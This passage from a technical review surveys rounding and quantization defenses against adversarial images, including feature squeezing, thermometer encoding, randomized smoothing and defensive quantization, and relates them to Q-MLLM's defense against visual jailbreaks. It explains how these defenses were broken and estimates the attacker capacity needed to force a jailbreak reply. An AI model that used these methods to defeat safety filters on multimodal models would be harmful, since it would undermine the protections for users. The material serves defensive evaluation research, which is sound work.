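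On CIFAR-10, using a much coarser codebook with two codewords and retraining the classifier on the rounded images raised robust accuracy at 2/255 to 46.70 percent, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.01 to 68.50 percent.

To explain the difference between datasets, Chen and colleagues counted how many distinct rounded images an attacker can produce from one original. In the median MNIST image, only 47 of the 784 pixels can change codeword, which leaves $2^{47}$ possible images, or about $10^{14}$. For CIFAR-10 with 300 codewords, the median is $300^{276}$, or about $10^{684}$. A large count does not prove that any of these images fools the classifier. The argument also depends on a normally trained network changing its label very close to most images, which makes it likely that at least one of the reachable rounded images is mislabeled.

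Chen and colleagues illustrate the resulting dilemma with single-pixel images, where the range from 0 to 1 is divided into $m$ intervals that alternate between two classes. With far fewer than $m$ codewords, each codeword covers intervals of both classes, and accuracy falls sharply. With about $m$ codewords, they lie so close together that a small change moves the pixel from one class to the other. They therefore expect pixel rounding to succeed only on the simplest datasets. This is a heuristic argument, not an impossibility theorem, and it applies to fragile classifiers. It does not apply to a network that is already robust, though such a network does not owe its robustness to rounding.

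The same counting gives a certificate, a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a particular image. By the triangle inequality, an attack can only change a pixel's codeword to one whose distance from the original pixel is less than the nearest codeword's distance plus $2\epsilon$. The image is certified if the classifier gives the right label for every combination of these codewords.

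On MNIST, this certified 96.43 percent of test images at a budget of 0.1, above the 94.18 percent that Chen and colleagues give as the best earlier result. It certified 24.96 percent at 0.2 and only 4.31 percent at 0.3. Most of the drop is due to computing time. At 0.3, 95.67 percent of the images had more than $2^{25}$ combinations, and Chen and colleagues did not check those images. The evidence for pixel rounding's best-known success, on MNIST at 0.3, is therefore mainly that attacks failed.

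### From pixels to learned codebooks

When a defender rounds pixels, the budget and the cell widths are in the same units. Q-MLLM rounds the vectors that come out of an encoder and a projection layer, and those can move much further than the pixels did. Chen and colleagues expect their argument to extend to defenses that work on patches, but the margin now has to be measured in the space of the codebook. If $e_a$ is the codebook entry nearest to a vector $h$, the distance from $h$ to the edge of its cell is

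$$m(h) = \min_{b \neq a} \frac{\lVert h - e_b \rVert^2 - \lVert h - e_a \rVert^2}{2 \lVert e_a - e_b \rVert}.$$

In the earlier two-entry example, this is $(0.45 - 0.25)/2 = 0.1$. Let $L$ be the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. A pixel perturbation $\delta$ cannot change the code if $L \lVert \delta \rVert < m(h)$.

This condition is hard to meet. The encoder that Zhao and colleagues use takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, with 338,688 color values in total. Changing each value by 8/255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 18.3. To protect a vector with a margin of 0.1, the encoder would have to shrink every such change by a factor of more than 180. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and Zhao and colleagues keep the vision encoder frozen while they train the projector and the codebooks.

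The guarantee also requires all 576 visual tokens to stay the same. If an attack had a 1 percent chance of changing each token independently, it would change at least one 99.7 percent of the time.

Q-MLLM's commitment loss pulls vectors toward their codebook entries, which may create the separated clusters that natural pixels lack. But it does this for training images, and an attacker looks for images whose vectors fall between the clusters. A worst-case stretching factor doesn't show how often attacks change tokens, but experiments on existing tokenizers have measured this.

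### How much room a codebook leaves

If codes can change, the next thing to ask is how much an attacker can express with them. Q-MLLM chooses one of 16,000 entries for each of 576 patches, so an image carries at most

$$576 \times \log_2 16{,}000 \approx 8{,}040 \text{ bits}.$$

This is far less than the roughly 2.7 million bits in the original pixels. But an attacker who freely chooses 20 text tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 controls only $20 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 299$ bits. The upper limit for the rounded image is 27 times higher, equivalent to about 540 freely chosen tokens.

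Bits seem to be a sensible unit for this comparison. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, forced small language models to continue a text with an exact sequence of tokens chosen in advance, either by changing the continuous vectors at the first few positions or by swapping the input tokens themselves. In a model with 70 million parameters, controlling one output token took about 1/24 of a position with the continuous attack and about eight positions with token swaps. Per bit, however, the two attacks were within a factor of two of each other in strength. This favors the capacity explanation, since continuous vectors gave the attacker more control mainly by holding more bits.

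Across models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, Fort found that an attacker has to control roughly 16 to 25 input bits to fix one output bit. At that rate, controlling 8,040 bits would let an attacker dictate 21 to 34 output tokens, and controlling 299 bits about one token. A jailbreak that only has to make the model begin with "Sure, here it is" needs to force a handful of tokens. This extrapolation is rough because Fort's models were small. A natural opening phrase should also be easier to force than an arbitrary sequence, though safety training may make it harder.

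An attacker also can't reach all 8,040 bits, even though a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each color channel of each pixel, or about 1.4 million bits in total. The limit comes from the encoder, whose layers mix information between patches, so changing one pixel affects many visual tokens and the attacker can't set each token separately. Some sequences of codes probably correspond to no image, and some codebook entries may never be the nearest to any vector the encoder produces. A small budget further restricts the attacker to codes whose cells lie close to the original vectors.

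Even a severe restriction can leave the attacker with a lot of capacity, though. An attacker who could switch each visual token between just two codes would still control 576 bits, nearly twice the capacity of the 20 text tokens. Those bits may be less useful, because two neighboring codes may mean almost the same to the language model, while two text tokens can mean opposite things.

### Proof by checking every input

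Rounding gives a complete guarantee when the set of rounded inputs is small enough to check one by one. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, did this for neural networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks take five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Rounding these to the grid of an existing lookup table leaves $32 \times 41 \times 41 \times 4 \times 4 = 860{,}672$ possible inputs. They evaluated all of them in under a second, which is enough to verify any rule about what the network must advise in a given situation. A conventional verifier took 171 seconds to check one rule on the larger network. Q-MLLM's codebook allows more than $10^{2421}$ sequences, which is too many to check this way.

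For images, rounding can make proofs easier without making the classifier safe. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, set the rounding step to twice the budget, so that each pixel could normally take only two values under attack. They combined this with networks whose weights and internal signals are also binary, and used a logic solver to determine exactly which test images an attacker could flip. The proofs became hundreds to thousands of times faster. The best networks classified 77.59 percent of MNIST images correctly under every possible attack at a budget of 0.3, but only 22.55 percent of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Real-valued networks of the same design had similar verified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

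Because the solver gives exact answers, these experiments also show how much accuracy under a gradient attack can overstate robustness. One CIFAR-10 network kept 22.79 percent accuracy under a gradient attack that used a surrogate for the binary steps, but its true robust accuracy was 11.13 percent. Another network, trained and attacked with a better surrogate, had 24.69 percent accuracy under attack and a true robust accuracy of 20.08 percent.

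A defender also has to verify the rounded model itself. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which networks verified as robust became vulnerable after conversion to low-precision arithmetic.

### Adding randomness

With any fixed rounding boundary, a tiny change can flip a pixel that lies right beside it. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) reduces this problem by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel. The defense then picks a few cluster centers from the image's noisy colors and replaces each pixel with the nearest center. An unmodified classifier labels the result.

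The same image now produces a whole distribution of rounded images. Let $M$ be the probability of the correct label minus that of the likeliest wrong one, and let $D$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions for the clean and the attacked image, a measure of how easily an observer could tell them apart. Zhang and Liang prove that the attacked image has a margin of at least

$$M - \sqrt{2D}.$$

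If $D < M^2/2$, the correct label remains the most likely, and a majority vote over repeated runs will recover it.

Since $M$ is at most 1, $D$ has to be below 0.5. With noise alone, the bound on $D$ is far too large. On MNIST, with a noise level of 0.15 and a budget of 0.1, it is $784 \times 0.1^2 / (2 \times 0.15^2) \approx 174$. Rounding helps because a pixel near a center nearly always rounds to that center, with or without the attack, and then adds almost nothing to $D$.

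Under a white-box attack on MNIST at this budget, the classifier's accuracy was 94.4 percent with the defense and 12.0 percent without it. On 1,000 ImageNet images, at budgets of 1, 2 and 4 grey levels out of 255, accuracy was 56.0, 46.0 and 29.4 percent with the defense and 16.0, 6.0 and 2.3 percent without it. Noise without rounding gave 57.3, 29.9 and 11.4 percent, so the noise accounted for all of the improvement at the smallest budget, and rounding helped only at the larger ones. When Zhang and Liang removed the noise, accuracy under attack became very low.

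They also replaced the centers drawn from each image with eight fixed colors. This lowered the accuracy of a smoothed version of the defense from 30.5 to 15.9 percent at a budget of 4, which suggests that codebooks that are the same for every image, like Q-MLLM's, may be less robust than ones fitted to each image.

These results come from an attack using ten steps of gradient ascent on the smoothed version, and a longer attack might do better. The certificate for ImageNet is much weaker. For a 299-by-299 color image with noise of 32 grey levels, a budget of one level gives a bound of about 131 for noise alone. Rounding reduces the bound to about a third of that, still far above 0.5. Zhang and Liang report that the certificate is informative only for budgets below 0.1 of a grey level. An ordinary image file cannot record a change that small. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against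 Adversarial Samples* (2018) likewise finds that randomizing a bit-depth defense forced white-box attackers to distort ImageNet pictures more, but did not stop them.

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, randomize the boundaries themselves. For each color value between 0 and 1, they draw a split point uniformly between 0 and $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is at least 0.5, and replace the value with the middle of the interval it falls in. If the split point lands above 1, the value becomes 0.5 and all information about it is lost. A change of $|\delta_i|$ matters only if the split point falls between the old value and the new one, which has probability $|\delta_i| / 2\lambda$. Adding up over the image, the chance that anything changes is at most

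$$\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_1}{2\lambda},$$

where $\lVert \delta \rVert_1$ is the sum of all the changes. No class can gain or lose a larger share of the votes than this.

The proof doesn't need the split points to be independent, so one random shift can move all of them together. Image files have a finite number of levels, so the defender can try every shift and compute the vote exactly. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) still describes the method as the state of the art for this kind of budget.

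On CIFAR-10 it certifies 36.46 percent of images against changes that sum to 4, compared with about 27 percent for the best earlier method. At that setting, accuracy on unattacked images is only 54.96 percent, and each color value has a 92 percent chance of becoming plain grey. Changing all 3,072 color values by 8/255 makes a total change of about 96, so the certificate covers changes of that size to at most 127 values. The method also needs about 3,100 runs of the classifier per image. To get the same guarantee for a vision-language model, a defender would have to reduce its answer to a result that can be decided by a vote across runs, such as whether it refuses, and run the model thousands of times on every prompt.

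## Image classifiers with rounded or re-encoded pixels

Most defenses that round pixels come with no proof that they work. Chen and colleagues complain that most preprocessing defenses are ad hoc and were tested only against the attacks known at the time. Other researchers have since re-tested several of these defenses with stronger attacks, including some designed for the purpose. All of this work concerns classifiers, which have to label a slightly altered picture correctly, rather than chat models, which have to refuse a request. But in both cases the attacker has to get past a rounding step whose gradient is zero.

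### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observe that image files record far more shades than anyone needs to recognize what is in the picture. To reduce a pixel value between 0 and 1 to $i$ bits, they multiply it by $2^i - 1$, round to the nearest whole number, and divide by $2^i - 1$. One bit leaves only black and white. Three bits leave eight levels per color channel, about 36 units apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They call any such simplification a squeezer. Their other squeezers blur the image without rounding it, for example with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood.

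They tested the squeezers with up to eleven attacks, using 100 images from each dataset. The attackers had the classifier's weights but did not know about the squeezer. Averaged over the attacks, one-bit rounding raised accuracy on attacked MNIST images from 13.0 to 62.7 percent and barely lowered accuracy on clean ones. Four-bit rounding raised it from 2.3 to 44.8 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color photographs, and from 2.8 to 52.1 percent on the larger photographs of ImageNet.

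The results varied a lot by attack. On MNIST, one-bit rounding always restored the right label when the attack had made limited changes to many pixels, but never did when another attack from the same family had changed a few pixels almost completely. Rounding can't undo a change from black to white because the pixel has crossed the rounding boundary.

Xu and colleagues do not recommend rounding as a defense by itself. They point out that an attacker who knows about one-bit rounding can set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks plain grey to a person, but rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wants. Rounding therefore creates a new way to hide a picture, because without it the classifier would also have received a nearly plain grey image.

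What they do propose is a detector. It runs the classifier on the original image $x$ and on each squeezed version $s(x)$, and compares the predicted probabilities $g$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_s \lVert g(x) - g(s(x)) \rVert_1 .$$

The score is 0 if squeezing does not change the prediction and 2 if it changes it completely. The detector rejects images that score above a threshold, which about 5 percent of ordinary images also exceed. The best combinations of squeezers caught 98.2 percent of successful attacks on MNIST, 84.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 85.9 percent on ImageNet. Rounding contributed little on CIFAR-10, where the best detector that used only rounding caught 44.6 percent of the attacks and one that used only a median filter caught 83.6 percent.

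On CIFAR-10, the combined detector caught at least 98 percent of the images made with Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. But it caught only 20.8 percent of those made with the fast gradient sign method, an older and cruder attack that changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Xu and colleagues suspect that the detector missed more of these images because the cruder attack makes larger changes.

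Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that the better attacks also get past feature squeezing if they make larger changes to the image. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for how far the wrong label's score must exceed all the others. At 10, the value Xu and colleagues had used, none of the attacked MNIST images got past the detector. At 40, between 87 and 100 percent did, depending on which wrong label the attacker wanted. On CIFAR-10, when any wrong label counted as a success, the success rate rose from 32 percent at 10 to 100 percent at 70.

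These attackers did not need to know how the squeezers worked, but they had to change the images more. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion rose from 0.27 to 2.83, measured as the Euclidean length of the change with pixel values between 0 and 1. Sharma and Chen think the altered photographs still look close to the originals, but they concede that one of their attacks, an iterated version of the gradient sign method, visibly distorted the MNIST digits.

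### An attack built for the squeezers

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed an attack specifically for this defense that needed much less distortion. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they ran the optimizer on the classifier without it. After every step, they rounded the current image and checked whether the classifier also mislabeled the rounded version. They repeated the search from many random starting points and kept the successful image with the least distortion.

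The attack worked on every MNIST image against one-bit rounding and on every CIFAR-10 image against three-bit rounding, but rounding forced it to make larger changes. On CIFAR-10, rounding raised the average distortion from 0.214 to 0.945, or from about 1 unit to about 4 units out of 255 if spread evenly over an image's 3,072 color values. The median filter did not increase the necessary distortion at all, although it had looked like the better squeezer when Xu and colleagues tested both against uninformed attackers.

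The 0.945 figure probably overstates what rounding achieves. He et al. also attacked a detector that combined three-bit rounding with a median filter, and got past it with every CIFAR-10 image at an average distortion of only 0.601. These images kept their wrong labels when squeezed, so they should also have worked against rounding alone. The search against rounding alone must have missed them, and a better search might find even smaller changes.

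Xu and colleagues replied by running this attack on their own MNIST classifier with a much stricter detection threshold. The attack's success rate fell from 100 to 68 percent, or to between 24 and 44 percent if the attacker needed a particular wrong label. When they clipped the changes to at most 0.3 per pixel, the success rate fell to 1 percent or less. They also note that the attack takes about 20 seconds per image, 60 times as long as the attack it builds on.

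This reply is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The attack had minimized total distortion with no limit on individual pixels, and clipping its result afterwards can miss better attacks that a search within the limit would find. With no limit on changes, the attacker could also submit a clean picture of a different digit, and the detector accepts about 96 percent of clean pictures, so the 68 percent is suspiciously low and must reflect a poor search. As for the time, Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense does not become more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the attack on color photographs because they had no suitable implementation of one of their filters.

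Randomly varying the cutoff between black and white around 0.5 reduced the attack's success rate from 68 to 17 percent. An attacker who optimized against three different cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5 percent, though with larger and more suspicious changes to the images.

### Bit depth and JPEG among five transformations

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo et al., 2017) tests five ways of processing an image before classification. Two of them quantize the image. One reduces each color value to three bits. The other, JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100, converts small blocks of the image into frequency components and rounds those instead of the pixels.

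The other three defenses work differently. Cropping and rescaling shifts the attacker's pattern, and the defense averages its predictions over several random crops. Total variance minimization drops random pixels and fills the gaps to make the image smoother. Image quilting rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. The set of patches is a little like a codebook, but quilting involves random choices and cuts the patches to fit where they overlap.

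The best of the five defenses kept over 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack that Guo and colleagues tried. They attributed much of this to random choices that an attacker could not know in advance. That explanation does not apply to three-bit rounding or JPEG, which always give the same output for the same image.

Athalye and colleagues got past all five. For the two quantizers, they used the straight-through estimator. For the random methods, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, and added a surrogate for total variance minimization and quilting, which have no usable gradient. Accuracy under the strongest defense fell to 0 percent, and the classifier gave the randomly chosen wrong label every time. They did this at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, a normalized distance of 0.01. (The paper is inconsistent about the corresponding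 absolute change, giving 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in its summary table.)

Three-bit rounding, which leaves eight levels, can move a color value by up to 18 units out of 255, so the identity function approximates it poorly. The gradients computed with that approximation were still good enough for the attack to succeed, which is evidence about other coarse quantizers too.

### Thermometer encoding

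A more ambitious defense came from Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*. They replace each color value $x$ with a row of zeros and ones. With $l$ levels, the $k$-th entry of the row is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, while 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The ones fill the row from one end, like the column in a thermometer, and the row contains no more information than the rounded value. Chen and colleagues describe the method as essentially a reduction in color depth with a fancier encoding, which was meant to break gradient descent.

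The encoding does change what the network can compute, though. The first layer of an ordinary network multiplies $x$ by a weight, so its response is proportional to $x$, and many tiny changes in the right directions can add up to a large effect. One theory blames adversarial images on this nearly linear behavior. With a thermometer code, the first layer has a separate weight $w_k$ for each entry, and the pixel contributes

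$$\sum_{k \,:\, k/l < x} w_k .$$

As $x$ grows, this sum changes in steps, and each step can go up or down by any amount. The network could, for example, learn to ignore differences between mid-range shades by keeping the weights for those steps near zero. Some adversarial images would then no longer exist.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives two reasons why the encoding might work: changes smaller than a level have no effect, and attackers have trouble computing gradients. Only the first removes any adversarial images, since the second, known as gradient masking, just makes them harder to find.

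Ordinary gradient ascent does not work on a thermometer code, so Buckman and colleagues designed their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). It gives each pixel an adjustable score for each level the pixel could reach within the allowed perturbation. The scores define a weighted mixture of the codes for those levels, and the mixture has a gradient. The attack adjusts the scores to increase the classifier's error, gradually sharpens the mixture, and then picks one level per pixel.

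They also used LS-PGA for adversarial training, running seven steps of the attack on each training image. They reported that this raised the best reported accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00 to 79.16 percent on CIFAR-10, and from 93.20 to 94.30 percent on MNIST. Without adversarial training, the encoding's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 50 percent at a budget of 8/255.

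Athalye and colleagues noticed that another of Buckman and colleagues' results did not fit with these. The thermometer model's accuracy fell to 67 percent on images that Buckman and colleagues had optimized against an ordinary adversarially trained model. A white-box attacker could have submitted the same images, so the thermometer model's true robust accuracy could not be above 67 percent, and LS-PGA must have missed some adversarial images.

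For their own attack, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, with a smoother function as the surrogate for the thermometer code:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\bigl(\max(x - k/l,\; 0),\; 1\bigr).$$

Each entry now rises gradually once $x$ passes its threshold. (Rounding the entries up to whole numbers gives back the real code. The paper says to round them down, which must be a mistake.) For a pixel at 0.66, the first six entries have a slope of 1 and the last four a slope of 0. The attack therefore adds up the slopes of the loss with respect to the first six entries and uses the total as the slope for the pixel. This approximation is crude because, for instance, it leaves out the seventh entry, which is the one a small increase in $x$ would switch on.

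Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced the accuracy of the thermometer model without adversarial training to 1 percent at a budget of 0.015, about 4/255, and to 0 percent at 8/255, where LS-PGA had left it at 50 percent. They found no measurable improvement over a standard model. For the adversarially trained version, they first reproduced the 80 percent accuracy under LS-PGA and then reduced it to 30 percent with their own attack. An adversarially trained model with no encoding kept 47 percent.

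The 17-point difference does not show the effect of the encoding itself, because the two models were trained on images from different attacks. Athalye and colleagues attribute the poor result to training against LS-PGA, which was comparatively weak. Isolating the effect of the encoding would require training a thermometer model on images from the stronger attack, which they do not report doing. The weak attack thus inflated the reported accuracy and also gave the model poor training examples. Anyone who adversarially trains a model with a codebook and uses a bad surrogate for the quantizer could have the same two problems.

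### Attacking without a gradient through the encoder

An attacker doesn't necessarily need a surrogate for the encoder. In *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), Hashemi, Cusack and Keller attacked the adversarially trained thermometer model of Athalye and colleagues with far less access. Their attacker can submit images and read the logits, the scores from which the classifier computes its probabilities, but doesn't have any of the weights or know that there is a defense. Researchers call this a gray-box attack.

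They began by making eight copies of the CIFAR-10 test images and adding random noise to each copy, with a wider range of noise each time. They recorded the defended model's logits for all of these images, then trained an ordinary network, the substitute, to reproduce them. With $N$ images $x_i$, noise $r_i$ and $K$ classes, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j} \bigl( Z_j(x_i + r_i) - Z'_j(x_i + r_i) \bigr)^2 ,$$

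where $Z$ stands for the logits of the defended model and $Z'$ for those of the substitute. The noisy copies let the substitute learn how the scores change in the neighborhood of each image. The thermometer code moves in jumps, but an image has thousands of color values that jump at different points, so the combined effect is presumably smooth enough for an ordinary network to imitate.

Since the substitute contains no rounding, the attacker can follow its gradients as usual. The attacker tests every candidate image on the real model, looking for a smaller change that also works after one succeeds and allowing larger changes if candidates keep failing.

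With four substitutes trained on different amounts of noise, the attack fooled the thermometer model on all 100 test images, taking about 69 seconds per image. With a single substitute, it fooled the model on 96 to 99 percent. But the attack had no fixed distortion budget, and its average distortion was 2.79. Changing every color value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a distortion of only 1.74, so many of these images must exceed the budget at which Athalye and colleagues measured 30 percent. The two results are compatible because the smaller budget makes the attack harder.

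On an undefended MNIST classifier, Hashemi and colleagues measured how much the attacker loses by not having the weights. The average distortion was 1.25 with a white-box attack, 1.57 with their method, and 3.10 when they trained the substitute without noise. They also got past SafetyNet, a detector that rounds some of a classifier's internal signals to four values, with 98 percent of the MNIST images they tried. Where the system does the rounding therefore makes little difference to this attack.

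### Signs of gradient masking

The 67 percent result for transferred images is an example of a more general test. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defense is masking gradients, and in each one an attack does worse than it logically should.

Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, because an attacker who has the model's weights can do everything that one without them can. Similarly, an attack with many steps should not do worse than one with a single step. If it does, it has probably become stuck at a point where no small change helps, even though more effective adversarial images exist further away.

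Random guessing provides another check. If any of 100,000 or more random changes within the budget fools the classifier, a gradient attack should have succeeded too. If the gradient attack failed, the gradient was pointing in an unhelpful direction.

The last two signs involve the attacker's budget. A larger budget should produce more successes, because it permits every image that a smaller one does and many others. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture with one of something else. Xu and colleagues measured a success rate of only 68 percent for an unlimited attack, which fails this test.

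Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not identify every case. If every attack a defender tries is equally weak, none will beat another, and the defense will look sound. If Buckman and colleagues had not tested transferred images, readers would have had less reason to doubt their 80 percent figure.

Most of these checks work just as well for a language model that accepts images. The test with no limit on the perturbation is harder to apply, because there may be no image that makes a particular model comply with a particular request. A defender can instead use cases with a known solution, as Carlini and colleagues did with their brute-forced prompts for GPT-2.

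Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018, including thermometer encoding and the transformations of Guo and colleagues. All nine were presented as robust against white-box attackers, but without a proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or unusable, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and the robustness claims for them held up.

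### What was left after the re-tests

The table compares the results. For attacks that had no fixed budget, it gives distortion as the average Euclidean length of the change.

| Defense | Dataset | Budget or distortion | First reported | Re-test | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 1 bit | MNIST | distortion 3.86 | 62.7% accuracy | He and colleagues | 0% |
| Rounding to 3 bits | CIFAR-10 | distortion 0.945 | 44.8% accuracy (4 bits) | He and colleagues | 0% |
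| Squeezing detector | CIFAR-10 | distortion 0.601 | 84.5% detected | He and colleagues | 0% detected |
| Squeezing detector | CIFAR-10 | distortion 2.83 | 84.5% detected | Sharma and Chen | 0% detected |
| Strongest of five transformations | ImageNet | normalized distance 0.01 | over 60% accuracy | Athalye and colleagues | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50% accuracy | Athalye and colleagues | 0% |
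| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 80% accuracy | Athalye and colleagues | 30% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | distortion 2.79 | 80% accuracy | Hashemi and colleagues | 0% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | – | Athalye and colleagues | 47% |

Some of the comparisons are inexact. For example, He and colleagues attacked a slightly different detector from the one that caught 84.5 percent. A zero at an unlimited budget is also weaker evidence than a zero at 8/255, because any classifier fails if the attacker can change the image enough. But He and colleagues needed only small distortions on CIFAR-10, well below the 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows.

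On natural images, only models with adversarial training kept any accuracy against an attacker with a fixed budget. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' findings on codewords fitted to the data. For color photographs, rounding alone only forced the attacker to change the image somewhat more, which is little help against a jailbreaker, who can submit any image.

MNIST is again the exception. Xu and colleagues combined one-bit rounding with an adversarially trained classifier and tested it against perturbations of up to 0.4, larger than the 0.3 used in training. The combination kept 94.2 percent accuracy, compared with 87.6 percent for rounding alone and 14.8 percent for adversarial training alone. The attacker did not know about the rounding, so these results overstate its benefit, but Chen and colleagues also found large gains on MNIST against an adaptive attack.

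Levine and Feizi's random split points and Zhang and Liang's randomized colors are two rounding defenses for natural images that have not been broken in this way. Both depend on randomizing the quantizer, not on quantization alone, and their proofs cover only small changes to the image.

*Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) makes a different case for plain rounding. It trains the classifier on discretized pixels from the start, in the hope that restricting the network to a smaller set of inputs will make it harder to fool. The paper reports robustness against an attacker who knows all the parameters and the discretization. However, that knowledge only helps an attacker who also has a good way to search for images that still fool the classifier after rounding. Buckman and colleagues' attacker knew as much about the thermometer code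 and still missed most of the adversarial images.

### Re-testing by AI agents

Researchers wrote all of these attacks by hand, usually for one defense at a time. This is slow, so a weak defense can go untested. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write and run attacks on published defenses on their own. A model's score for each defense is its attack's success rate. The benchmark uses defenses for image classifiers because there are so many of them.

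In March 2025, they judged the task to be hard but not intractable for the models of the time. They noted that even expert researchers struggle to evaluate such defenses, although most people in the field consider them much easier to break than traditional security systems. An agent that did well would be producing research-quality results. AI agents have become much better at programming and research since then, so scores from early 2025 are weak evidence of what a current agent could do.

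Developers of a new rounding defense can now have an agent try dozens of surrogates, substitutes and restarts before they publish, and it is reasonable to expect them to do so, since an attacker can do the same. If the agent succeeds, the defense can be broken within the budget the agent used. If it fails, another attack might still work, but the search was much more thorough than the ten or a hundred gradient steps many defenders have settled for.

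## Quantization inside the network, from low-precision classifiers to Q-MLLM

Feature squeezing and thermometer encoding round an image before the network processes it. Q-MLLM rounds vectors computed by an image encoder, so any perturbation passes through many layers before it reaches the quantizer. Before Q-MLLM, engineers had built image classifiers that round their internal signals, mostly to save memory and energy, and some researchers tried to use this rounding as a defense.

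### Low-precision classifiers

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that ordinary low-precision classifiers are easier to attack than full-precision ones, even though rounding internal signals ought to erase small perturbations. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with its internal signals rounded to between one and five bits, and attacked it using the one-step gradient sign method with perturbations of up to 8/255. At full precision, accuracy was 94.8 percent on clean images and 39.3 percent under attack. Five-bit rounding left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 94.7 percent but lowered accuracy under attack to 30.2 percent, and four-bit rounding lowered accuracy under attack to 19.0 percent.

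The cause, they argue, is that the perturbation grows on its way through the network. If $A$ is a layer's output for the clean image and $A'$ its output for the attacked one, the relative size of the disturbance is

$$D = \frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}.$$

Rounding to three bits reduced $D$, measured after the first layer, at small budgets but increased it at budgets above 3/255. Rounding erases a disturbance that stays inside a cell, but when a disturbance crosses a boundary, rounding enlarges it to a full step. Later layers amplify the disturbance further, so an attack that starts small can become too large for rounding to remove.

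Lin and colleagues therefore penalize layers that stretch distances. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ stretches nothing if $W^\top W = I$, so they add

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \sum_l \lVert W_l^\top W_l - I \rVert^2$$

to the training loss. The penalty lowers the network's Lipschitz constant, the same quantity that decides whether a pixel perturbation can push a vector out of its cell.

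With the penalty, low-precision networks became slightly more robust than full-precision ones. At $\beta = 0.001$, accuracy under attack was 49.1 percent at full precision and 49.8 to 51.8 percent with rounding. The best low-precision network scored 12.5 points above the ordinary full-precision network, and the penalty alone accounts for 9.8 of those points.

These figures come from a one-step attack. Lin and colleagues also used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, in this case ten. They combined one-bit rounding and the penalty with different kinds of training, and tried images transferred from a separately trained network. These are the accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

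| Training | One-step attack | PGD | Transferred PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39 | 1 | 64 |
| Normal, with Defensive Quantization | 53 | 4 | 50 |
| Adversarial (one step from a random start) | 52 | 43 | 91 |
| Adversarial (one step), with Defensive Quantization | 63 | 50 | 92 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 46 | 44 | 83 |
| Adversarial (PGD), with Defensive Quantization | 53 | 50 | 86 |

Without adversarial training, Defensive Quantization kept only 4 percent accuracy against ten steps of PGD. It added 6 or 7 points to adversarially trained networks, but the comparison did not include a full-precision network with the same penalty, so the rounding may have contributed little of that gain. With normal training, accuracy on transferred PGD images fell from 64 to 50 percent, which contradicts Lin and colleagues' claim that their method consistently improves robustness to transferred images.

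They did, however, guard against gradient masking by using a straight-through estimator for all their attacks on rounded networks. They also re-tested an earlier defense that rounded signals after a tanh function. With adversarial training and two-bit signals, that defense kept 71.03 percent accuracy under a white-box attack, compared with 50.51 percent for a full-precision network. Transferred images lowered it to 61.57 percent, so the white-box attack had missed many images that could fool the network. A two-bit network without the tanh function kept 48.90 percent, slightly less than the full-precision network. They concluded that "simple quantization cannot help to improve robustness".

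Zhao and colleagues describe *Defensive Quantization* as a defense that exploits discretization barriers, and they cite it as an inspiration for Q-MLLM. But most of the benefit in *Defensive Quantization* came from its penalty on stretching, which Q-MLLM does not have.

### Other classifiers with missing gradients

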